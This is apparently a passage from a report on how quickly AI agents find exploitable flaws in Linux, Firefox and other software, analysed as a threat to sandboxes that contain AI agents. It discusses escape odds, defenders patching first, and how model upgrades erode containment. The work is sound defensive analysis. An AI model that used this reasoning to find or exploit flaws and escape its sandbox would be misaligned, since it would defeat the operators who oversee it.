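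By the end of the study, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the Linux kernel, were preparing fixes for another 43, and were publicly discussing 299 more, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also puts the share under public discussion at a third. These three groups contain 403 flaws, or 42.5% of the total, which leaves 545 in none of them. OpenAI's agents had written a proposed fix for every flaw, but the company was still reviewing the remaining fixes and planned to send them to the maintainers gradually.

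The 42.5% figure may overstate the collision rate between OpenAI's agents and everyone else, because the counts do not separate other people's discoveries from OpenAI's own reports. The counts include work by other researchers, but OpenAI had also sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed fixes, starting with the most serious flaws. If OpenAI's reports led to all 104 of the fixes made or in preparation, the overlap falls to 299 out of 948, or 32%. It falls further if OpenAI's reports also started some of the public discussions.

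The true overlap could also be higher than 42.5%, because other people may have found some of the 545 and reported them privately or kept them for their own use. The counts don't include a starting date for the other searches, so they don't provide a rate for any stated period.

AI reports had flooded the Linux security list for months, yet more than half of the flaws this model found (545) had left no public trace. An operator who relied on public information could not have known about them. That is a serious problem for Torvalds's conclusion, at least when the searcher is a model that few others can use.

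If defenders had an independent 42.5% chance of finding each flaw, an agent that had found three flaws would still have a 92% chance of holding at least one that the defenders had missed. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, but the collision rate would still have to be very high to protect a sandbox from an agent that finds many flaws.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two searches can also help estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the marked fish are in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

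Suppose one search of a sandbox finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 20 in common. The second search has found 20% of the first search's flaws. If those flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, the second search has also found 20% of the total, so the estimated total is 80/0.2 = 400. The two searches together have found 160 distinct flaws, which leaves an estimated 240 undiscovered. In general, if the searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*.

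With only 20 flaws in common, luck has a large effect on the estimate. Even if every assumption behind the method holds, the usual formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% range of roughly 260 to 510 flaws in total.

If the searches are independent, the same calculation also makes the collision rate, the share of one party's finds that the other has also found, an estimate of the share of all the flaws that the other has found. An overlap of 42.5% would then mean that other people had found 42.5% of the comparable flaws in the code that OpenAI searched, which was only about 7% of the kernel. Estimating the total number of comparable flaws in that code would also require the number that those people had found there. A low overlap would mean much less if most of the other researchers had been looking elsewhere.

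The method goes wrong when some flaws are easier than others for both searchers. Suppose the sandbox really has 880 flaws, of which 40 are easy for current AI models and 840 are hard. Two models search it:

| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (840) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by model A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Found by model B | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Found by both | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Within each group, the two models search independently. Model A finds three-quarters of the easy flaws and model B finds half, so both find three-eighths of them, or 15. Model A finds one in 12 of the hard flaws and model B finds one in 14, so both find one in 168, or 5. In total, model A again finds 100 flaws, model B finds 80, and 20 are found by both, so the formula again gives 400. This estimate is less than half the true number because three-quarters of the shared finds come from a small group of easy flaws.

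The size of the error depends on how closely the two models' chances of finding each flaw rise and fall together. Let *N* be the true total, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> the average chances that each model finds a flaw, and *C* the covariance of those chances across all the flaws. The covariance is positive if flaws that are easier for one model tend to be easier for the other. For large numbers of flaws, the estimate comes out at about

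*N* × *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *C*).

The estimate is right on average if *C* is zero and too low if *C* is positive. Models with similar training, tools and instructions are likely to find the same flaws, so *C* is probably positive for them and may be large.

Even the human data suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Herr and colleagues found that at least three parties had reported about 20% of Chrome's rediscovered flaws and about 30% of Firefox's and Android's. If extra reports had been spread at random over all the flaws in each project, those shares would have been only about 6% for Chrome, 7% for Firefox and 12% for Android. Differences in how long flaws stayed open may explain part of the gap, but we would also expect such a gap if a few easily found flaws received most of the duplicate reports.

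The formula can also overestimate the total number of flaws. This happens when two teams specialize in different parts of the code and so share few finds, or when the maintainers fix the first team's flaws before the second team can look for them. To get a useful estimate, an operator should therefore have both teams search the same version of the same code, using methods that differ as much as possible.

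Two runs of the same model are the worst choice for this purpose, because flaws that the model can never find don't affect the counts, however many there are. If each run found the same 100 flaws, the formula would give a total of 100, which suggests that none were left. The runs would show only that the model had found nearly everything it could by searching in that way.

The same similarity helps an operator contain a particular agent. An operator who uses the agent's own model to search the sandbox for flaws, and fixes those it finds, has a good chance of removing the ones the agent would find first. This protection weakens if the agent has more time, better tools or a different approach than the search had, or if the operator puts a stronger model in the same sandbox.

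## How fast AI agents find flaws

An operator who uses the agent's own model to search a sandbox for flaws is trying to find them before the agent does, so it matters a lot how many the search finds per day or per dollar. Published rates are hard to compare because companies differ in what they count as a discovery.

A candidate is a place in the code that a model has flagged as a possible flaw. A reproduced flaw is a candidate that someone has confirmed by making the running software misbehave. An exploitable flaw is one with a working exploit, which shows what an attacker would gain. A model can produce candidates very quickly if most of them are wrong, so a high candidate rate means little by itself. To escape, a contained agent needs an exploitable flaw and an exploit that works from inside its sandbox.

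### One run on the Linux kernel

The most complete counts come from the Linux search that OpenAI published in November 2026, in which more than half of the exploitable flaws had left no public trace. OpenAI calls the stages of the search scouting, analysis, validation, exploitability assessment and patch generation. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, the agents examined 5,034 sections of code, totaling about 2.8 million lines, and their use of the model would have cost a customer $1.21 million. The run took about ten days.

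| What counts as a find | Number | Per day | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 2,308 | 231 | $520 |
| Reproduced flaw | 1,724 | 172 | $700 |
| Flaw shown to give administrator rights | 948 | 95 | $1,280 |
| Exploit that also worked in a hardened test environment | 21 | 2 | $58,000 |

Each cost is the whole bill divided by the corresponding count. The $520 per candidate is an upper limit, because the bill also covers model use in the later stages. The $1,280 per exploitable flaw matches the figure in Kovacs (2026), *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

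The daily rates are less certain. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) gives the length of the run as 30 hours, which would mean about 760 exploitable flaws a day, but the shorter time may cover only part of the process. A daily rate also depends as much on how many agents a company runs at once as on how good they are. Twice as many agents could finish in about half the time for the same money. The cost per flaw is therefore the safer figure to apply to other searches.

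About 75% of the candidates were reproducible, and 55% of those proved exploitable. Some of the others can still do harm. The agents also demonstrated 291 flaws that leak information, which can help an attacker who needs several flaws to escape. A better agent might also exploit flaws that these agents could not.

The agents wrote 1,169 working exploits that gained administrator rights, but some used the same flaw. Counting exploits instead of flaws would have raised the apparent rate by 23%.

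OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that most of the testing used typical Linux systems with their usual protections on. OpenAI also tried the exploits in the hardened environment that Google built for its kernelCTF competition. This environment matters most for containment, and it exposes much less of the kernel to an attacker. Only 21 of the exploits for administrator rights worked there, along with 25 of those that leak information.

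A sandbox also limits how much of the kernel an agent can reach, so $58,000 may be a better estimate than $1,280 of the cost of a usable flaw. The estimate is still rough because the competition's environment is not an agent sandbox, and an agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine would still be inside it. The cost might also fall substantially if the agents searched only the code they can reach in the hardened environment.

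Twenty-one from one run by one company is a large number by human standards. OpenNET counts 26 successful exploits of the same kind by all competitors in the competition's 2026 season up to early November.

OpenNET also compares the cost per flaw with the $20,000 to $70,000 that two hacking contests pay for a comparable exploit. By that comparison, the AI search is 16 to 55 times cheaper. This overstates the savings, because a prize has to cover a researcher's failed attempts as well as the successful one, while OpenAI's figure excludes the cost of the staff who built the system and reviewed its results. If only the exploits that worked in the hardened environment count, the cost per exploit is within the range of the prizes.

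The run also gives a density of about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines examined. The scouting agents chose their 7% of the kernel because it looked promising, so the rest probably has fewer such flaws per line, and extrapolating to a total of more than 13,000 is probably too high. The density also can't be used to estimate the flaws in Firecracker's 50,000-line monitor, which is a very different and much simpler program.

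### Gains from one model to the next

Until recently, it was news when an AI model found even one software flaw. Google's Big Sleep agent found its first latent flaw in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In 2025 a security researcher, Heelan, found one in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model, using no tools or agent software. Heelan had been auditing the same part of the kernel and had meant only to test the model quickly on flaws already found there.

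Comparisons between models became possible in 2026, when companies began to run successive models on the same task. OpenAI lists the fact that stronger models find more flaws among the main findings of its Linux work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the numbers. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, exploited 948 Linux flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same agent software. (OpenNET names two older models as the ones behind the 948, but the other accounts agree on GPT-6 Cyber or an unreleased security model.)

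Anthropic has published two comparisons of Claude models on Firefox. In the first, Mozilla found ten times as many flaws with Claude Mythos Preview as with an earlier Claude model, according to a summary on daily.dev. In the second, Anthropic asked its models to write working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

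| Task | Earlier model | Later model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a specified flaw (OpenAI's ExploitGym test) | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 1.5 |
| Find and exploit flaws in Linux | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 | 5.7 |
| Find flaws in Firefox | Earlier Claude model | Mythos Preview: 271 | 10 |
| Write exploits for fixed Firefox flaws | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 | 90 |

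The ratios run from 1.5 to 90, so no single number describes how much better the new model is. Part of the spread comes from the choice of models. The ExploitGym comparison uses two security models, while the Linux comparison uses a security model and one that OpenAI had not specialized, so its ratio of 5.7 reflects both a newer generation and tuning.

Another part comes from the number of steps in the task. An agent has to choose the right code, notice the flaw, reproduce it and write the exploit. If the chance of success at each of these four steps rises by a factor *g*, the number of flaws exploited rises by *g*<sup>4</sup>. A 55% gain at each step would therefore multiply the final count by 5.8. Scores on a test of one step, such as ExploitGym, can rise modestly while the whole search yields several times as many exploitable flaws.

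The 90-fold increase is large mainly because the older model succeeded only twice. With so few successes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to more than 700, if the two models made similar numbers of attempts. The comparison does establish that models went from almost never writing such exploits to writing them routinely. A month before publishing the result, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

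That change matters for containment because counting the flaws found would not have revealed most of it. An operator who tested Opus 4.6 could reasonably have concluded that it might notice an escape flaw but would be unlikely to use one, and that conclusion would have been out of date with the next model.

In the earlier example of ten hidden flaws, a searcher 5.7 times better would reach even odds in about six weeks instead of eight months. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI measured the factor between two AI models and the eight months assumed a made-up hazard. But it shows that replacing a model with its successor can greatly shorten the time an unchanged sandbox stays secure.

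In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by at most 59%.

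Eighteen months of progress in models therefore improved results far more than a tenfold increase in spending did. The test measured how far agents got through a network, which takes different skills from finding latent flaws, and it predates Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber. If the same pattern holds for finding latent flaws, limiting an agent's budget would help, but an operator who kept the limit and upgraded the model would soon lose most of the benefit.

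### Firefox and Project Glasswing

Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150. The records that Herr and colleagues used contain 472 Firefox flaws for 2012–2016, or about 94 a year, mostly of high or critical severity. The 271 may include many less serious flaws, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity. These are a closer match to the earlier records, and they amount to most of a year's worth at the 2012–2016 rate, even though Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

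The Firefox work with Mythos Preview was part of a larger programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to about 50 partners so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything as capable. In the programme's first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. According to daily.dev, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, with a lower share of false alarms than human testers produce.

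The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* described the 10,000 vulnerabilities as candidates. Reviewers had validated 1,726 of them and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical severity, and maintainers had fixed 97. Glasswing's first month yielded more than 300 flaws a day counting all candidates, or about three a day counting only fixed flaws.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for the open-source part of this work. Its totals cover findings by all Claude models between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

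| Stage | Findings | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 104 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 | 16 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 14 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's 104 a day counts candidate flaws, while the 95 a day in OpenAI's run counts exploitable ones, so the two rates measure very different things. Anthropic's figure is also a yearly average, which doesn't show the recent pace because Glasswing launched only in April. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings five months into the project, and its percentages imply a total of about 26,000 candidates at that point. If that was early September, the models added roughly 200 candidates a day over the following two months.

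The number of confirmed flaws is also a poor measure of how fast the models work, because human review is the slowest step, according to Anthropic. The six firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. If the same share of the rest is real, the models found nearly 36,000 flaws in a year, or 98 a day. But the firms prioritized findings that looked serious, so the rest may be less reliable.

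The 6,009 flaws that Anthropic counts as confirmed include some that others had already reported, and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because ordinary use would rarely reach the code. Some would be of no use to an attacker. Maintainers received 3,225 findings directly, without outside review, and these may include false alarms.

A contained agent would not have to wait for any of these reviewers. It can test a candidate flaw by trying to exploit it, and a working exploit is enough confirmation. Human review slows down only the defenders, who have to be sure a flaw is real before they ask a volunteer maintainer to spend time on it. OpenAI's automated count of working exploits is therefore a better model for an agent trying to escape than Anthropic's count of reviewed findings.

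### How much to trust the companies' figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI announced its model to customers in *GPT‑6 Cyber* the day after the Linux results appeared. OpenAI says one run found the 948 flaws. If other runs found fewer and OpenAI did not publish them, the published rate would overstate what to expect from the next search.

In May, Schneier denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought there was "something fishy" about how few of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has since begun to publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When the details of a flaw come out, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic did not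 invent or alter the finding afterwards. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November.

The number of fixes was low at least partly because maintainers hadn't heard about most of the findings. VulnCheck found that after five months only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed 0.8%. By November maintainers had fixed three times as many, though this was still under 2% of the candidates.

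Independent evidence indicates that many of the flaws are real. Linux developers had fixed 61 of OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws by the end of the study, and Mozilla began releasing fixes for the Firefox flaws soon after it received the reports. Human researchers also checked the Linux findings before OpenAI reported them, according to the Axios story in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). This evidence supports the flaw counts, but OpenAI is the only source for the cost and time.

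News coverage has sometimes blurred the stages further. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, says the run found and fixed nearly 1,000 flaws. The agents had drafted a fix for each flaw, but a fix doesn't protect users until maintainers accept it and operators install it.

Severity ratings can also be wrong. In the first month of Glasswing, roughly a third of the flaws that reviewers validated were less severe than the model's rating of high or critical. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber also showed 30 known Firefox issues to be more serious than people had thought. Such underrated flaws are arguably more worrying for containment, because operators and maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first. An agent that recognizes the real importance of a flaw everyone else has rated as minor may have a long time to use it.

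The main advantage of OpenAI's count is that a working exploit resolves much of the dispute about how severe a flaw is. But the exploit shows only what the flaw does on the test machine. The fall from 948 to 21 in the hardened environment is the clearest example of how much results depend on the setting.

The agents in these searches also had better conditions than a contained agent would have. They had the source code, copies of the software to test against, a division of labour designed for the task and a budget of over a million dollars. Many sandbox products are open source, so an agent with internet access could read their code, and one without access might remember some of it from training. Testing is harder to arrange, because an agent that can't build a private copy of its sandbox has to try its exploits on the real one, where a failed attempt might crash the machine or alert the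 operator.

Because of these advantages, the published rates probably overstate what an agent could do alongside its ordinary work. They overstate the abilities of an agent assigned to security research much less, because its operator may give it source code, test machines and a large budget for that work.

### What happened to the public record

If AI agents find flaws this quickly, the effect should be visible in public statistics that no AI developer controls, and it is clearly visible in those for Linux. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, counted about 500 CVEs fixed in each release for several years, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the number has now risen to nearly 2,000. New releases come out every nine or ten weeks, so the rate has risen from about 7 a day to about 30. OpenAI's run found exploitable flaws at about three times the current Linux rate, in only 7% of the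 code.

Models other than the restricted American ones are also being used to find flaws. TechSpot attributes the discovery of more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including Linux, to work with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

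Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from wider data. It examined statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws, and found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaw that people discover. Google develops AI models too, but these statistics don't depend on how well its models perform in a chosen test.

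The change in the types of flaws found matters for anyone using the older data. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the type of error made little difference to a flaw's lifetime, but they studied flaws that people had found with the tools of the time. If AI finds a different mix, the flaws in the older data are a poor sample of those an agent would use.

Across all software, the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Submissions to NIST were up by only about a third in the first quarter, so most of the growth must have come later. If publications grew in line with submissions, the rate of publication from April to mid-November was more than two and a half times the 2025 average.

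CVE counts can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, but few of those reasons would raise them within a few months, across so many projects, just as AI agents began searching for flaws.

Forecasters did not expect this increase. In its yearly forecast, published in February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave a central estimate of about 59,000 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from about 30,000 to 118,000. The actual count passed the central estimate months before the end of the year and was about 70% above it by mid-November. If the April-to-November pace continues, the year will end close to 118,000, the top of the interval.

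The forecast was still useful, because its wide interval showed in February that the total could reach 118,000. Organizations that planned only for the central estimate of 59,000 were badly unprepared. Similarly, when an operator estimates how long a sandbox will hold, a safe plan depends on the bad end of the range, even though the central estimate is easier to quote.

The forecast also shows the weakness of projecting future disclosures from past counts. The number of disclosures depends on how many flaws exist, how well people search and how quickly they process what they find. A projection works as long as all three change slowly. In 2026 the quality of the search changed within months, and several years of steady counts contained no sign of the change. The historical hazard rates for secret flaws have the same weakness.

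Projecting the new pace forward is no safer than projecting the old one. Another strong model could raise the pace again, while a shortage of reviewers could hold down the public count even as models find more flaws. Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws include more than 31,000 that no outside firm has reviewed. If many of those are real, the 2026 total understates how many flaws AI has already found.

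## Whether fixing flaws uses them up

The surge in flaw reports in 2026 could make containment more secure. Software contains a finite number of flaws, AI agents find them quickly, and maintainers can run those agents before an attacker does. If maintainers keep fixing what the agents find, a contained agent should eventually have no flaws left to exploit. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, made this case after the first large AI search of the browser. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Holley called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no flaw in the batch that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggested that the AI was mainly finding flaws that people could also find, but faster.

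The supply of flaws is finite at any given moment, but it will run out only if fixes remove flaws faster than new code adds them and defenders find every flaw that a contained agent would find. More than 20 years ago, researchers were already arguing about whether fixing flaws makes a measurable difference.

### The debate over depletion

If a release has a limited stock of flaws and people keep removing them, they should find fewer each month as the release ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating system releases, each with between 39 and 111 recorded flaws, and found no clear trend in any of them. Rescorla then grouped about 1,400 flaws by the year they entered the code. Of the four years tested, only 1999 showed a significant decline. Combining all the flaws gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but this exaggerates how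 fast flaws run out, because the data for programs released late in the study could include only flaws found soon after release.

The data were too limited to show whether fixing flaws depletes them. For two of the four releases, the best-fitting curves had the rate of discovery halving in about two years, which would be substantial depletion. But the standard errors were nearly as large as the estimates, so the records are also consistent with no depletion. Rescorla concluded only that nobody could rule out a constant rate. The argument covered only the routine discovery of familiar kinds of flaws, and Rescorla allowed that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

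In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment objected that Rescorla's database often gave the wrong age for a flaw. People who report a flaw tend to test only the current version, so an old flaw can look new. Ozment studied OpenBSD flaws whose origins could be traced in the project's records, and found signs of depletion. A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and still found depletion, but it began later and went more slowly than Ozment had first estimated.

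Ozment and Schechter tracked flaws already present in the version of OpenBSD released in May 1998. Over the next seven and a half years, people reported 58 of these flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In the model that best fitted the data, the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days, which implied that searchers had found about two-thirds of the original flaws. At that pace, the rate takes about seven years to halve.

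Part of the decline could also reflect less searching, but nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws in OpenBSD. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 flaws in Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A similar link between searchers and reports could explain some of OpenBSD's decline, although writing fixes isn't the same as searching for flaws.

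The estimate that two-thirds of the flaws were gone also depended on who was searching at the time. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, but nobody reported it then.

New code also kept adding flaws. Of the flaws reported during the study, 38% entered the code after May 1998. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both projects, but the code added in each release did not become reliably safer. Some of the fall is an artefact, because people have had the least time to find flaws in the newest releases. A tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than seven years, so many flaws in its 2019 and 2020 releases were presumably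 still hidden when the second study ended.

OpenBSD and Firefox may not be typical. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, found that the number of security bugs did not consistently rise or fall across projects from one version to the next, although some projects had strong trends.

### The quiet period after a release

If the easiest flaws are found first, discoveries should be most frequent just after a release and then slow down. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues found the opposite in 700 releases of 38 popular programs between 1990 and 2007. They compared the wait from a release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the wait from the first flaw to the second. At a steady rate of discovery, the first wait would be longer about half the time. It was longer in 62% of releases, with a median of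 110 days. Software makers sometimes disclose several flaws together, which shortens the second wait and may explain part of the difference.

Clark and colleagues attributed the quiet period mainly to the time attackers need to become familiar with a program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found also affected earlier versions, so it had been missed in at least one release and was probably not easy to find. The wait for the first flaw was also shorter, relative to the wait for the second, when the first flaw was in reused code than when it was in new code, apparently because attackers already knew the reused code.

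Finding no flaws in the first few months after a new sandbox release is therefore weak evidence that it has few. AI agents will probably find the first flaws sooner, because they can read code quickly. Reused code would also help them, since whatever an agent learns about one kernel applies to every sandbox that runs on it.

### How the stock refills

In a simple model where developers keep adding code, fixing flaws can reduce their number but not eliminate them. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month, and people find and fix 10% of the flaws present at the start of each month. A stock of *S* flaws becomes 0.9*S* + 20 a month later. The stock stops changing at 200 flaws, because the 10% that people remove then equals the 20 that arrive. In general, if new code adds *a* flaws a month and people remove a fraction *r* of the stock each month, the stock settles at *a*/*r*.

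If the stock starts above 200, the excess shrinks by 10% a month, halving about every seven months. A better search lowers the level at which the stock settles but cannot bring it to zero. If maintainers removed half the flaws each month, the stock would still settle at 40. If AI tools also helped developers write code twice as fast, with the same number of flaws per line, the level would double.

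Now suppose maintainers used to remove only 2% of the flaws each month, so the number of flaws had settled at 1,000. Then they adopt an AI system that raises the removal rate to 10%.

| Time since the change | Hidden flaws | Flaws found that month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| 7 months | 583 | 58 |
| 1 year | 426 | 43 |
| 2 years | 264 | 26 |
| 3 years | 218 | 22 |

Before the change, maintainers found 20 flaws a month. Several years later they are again finding about 20 a month, although the stock of flaws is only a fifth as large. A steady rate of reports can therefore come from a large stock or a small one. If the stock is being depleted, discoveries jump after the search improves, then gradually return to the rate at which new flaws arrive.

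The stock of flaws could reach zero if developers stopped adding code and only fixed flaws. At a removal rate of 10% a month, 200 flaws would fall below one in just over four years, assuming the fixes added no new flaws. Operators can get part of this benefit by choosing sandbox software that changes slowly but still receives fixes.

### Firefox after its first large AI search

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox throughout 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two* puts the April total at 423.

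It is harder to tell whether the decline has followed, because the figures for later releases measure something different. They come from the lists of flaws published with each release, which can leave out most of the fixes. Brinkmann (2026) noticed that even Firefox 150 appeared to fix only the usual number of flaws, despite its many fixes from the Mythos Preview search.

| Period or release | Flaws | What the figure counts |
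|---|---|---|
| 2025, each month | 20–30 | All security fixes |
| January 2026 (Firefox 147) | 16 | Flaws listed for the release |
| February and March 2026, each month | 60–70 | All security fixes |
| April 2026 | 423 | All security fixes |
| May 2026 (Firefox 151) | More than 30 | Flaws listed for the release |
| June 2026 (Firefox 152) | 42 | Flaws listed for the release |

The number of listed flaws doesn't show a decline. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026011359* (2026) counted 16 for January's release, PCWorld (2026) reported more than 30 for May's, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) counted 42 for June's. In July, Mozilla (2026) was still crediting outside researchers with finding high-impact flaws in Firefox 153. The total number of fixes could have fallen sharply over these months without affecting the lists, so the figures neither confirm depletion nor rule it out.

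Successive AI searches are more informative. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and a search with Mythos Preview led to 271 two releases later. The second search led to about 12 times as many fixes because the second model could find flaws that the first had missed. This suggests that the first search had not used up a substantial part of the supply of flaws.

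OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, almost half as many as the 180 that Mythos Preview had found. The 81 were announced about seven months after Firefox 150, and some may have come from code that Mozilla added in the meantime. Firefox was already receiving 20 to 30 security fixes a month before the AI searches began, so several months of new code could plausibly account for many of the 81. The drop from 180 to 81 is therefore a hint that fixing flaws uses them up, though the two models may also differ in which flaws they find.

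### One project, two AI systems

A smaller project shows more clearly how much the stock of findable flaws depends on the searcher. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes what happened to radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs. Pancake maintains most of its more than a million lines of code as a hobby. The code had already been through years of fuzzing and other automated checks when, early in 2026, pancake got access to Daybreak, an OpenAI security system, and fixed all the bugs it found.

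In October, pancake signed the project up for a free scanning service from Anthropic. Two weeks later the service sent 372 more reports, each with a way to reproduce the flaw. The maintainer could test every one and found no false positives.

The radare2 project had no unfixed flaws that the first AI system had found, but the second system found 372. Some may have been new, because the project kept changing between the two searches. The reports range from serious flaws to ways of making the program run out of memory, and many would be useless for an attack. But a mature project is unlikely to have gained 372 flaws in well under a year, so the first system had probably missed most of them.

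The model may not explain all of the difference. pancake gave much of the credit to Anthropic's private software around the model, which builds the program, runs it and checks each finding. pancake also thought that the instructions submitted with the project had helped.

Following up on one report could also reveal another four bugs, partly because Anthropic's proposed fixes often left similar mistakes in nearby code. The 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, although these include duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. In four days, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws, with help from AI agents and time off from an employer to do the work.

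In the stock model, each searcher has its own stock, which is the set of flaws it can find. Fixing a flaw lowers the stock of every searcher that could have found it. Replacing a searcher with a better one raises the stock at once, even if the code doesn't change. Suppose the removal rate is still 10% and 20 new flaws still arrive each month, but every six months a stronger model makes another 100 existing flaws findable. The stock, which would otherwise settle at 200, eventually moves between about 413 just after each new model arrives and about 313 just before the next.

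This can't continue forever in code that stays the same, because each new model leaves fewer old flaws for its successors. Holley may therefore be right in the long run. But the jump from 22 flaws to 271 in Firefox and the 372 late reports in radare2 suggest that new systems were still uncovering many old flaws in 2026. For now, when a system stops finding flaws, it has probably reached the limit of its own ability rather than found them all.

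### The rising cost of new flaws

Defenders gain an advantage over an attacker who uses the same methods. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured it for fuzzers that generate inputs partly at random. They ran the fuzzers on nearly 300 programs for more than four years of processor time, then calculated how the results would change if more machines produced inputs faster. With twice the machines, a fuzzer could find the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time required exponentially more machines, so each additional flaw might require doubling the number again.

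To see why, suppose the easiest flaw takes an average of a million random inputs to trigger, the next two million, the next four million, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then lets the fuzzer find about one more flaw, whether it started with ten machines or ten thousand. The flaws it could already find turn up twice as fast.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical search by Google. Its fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, stop finding flaws, so it uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more critical flaws, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five others in a month, and might find fewer. Google's advantage depends on fixing the five flaws, because rediscovering them would take little computing power.

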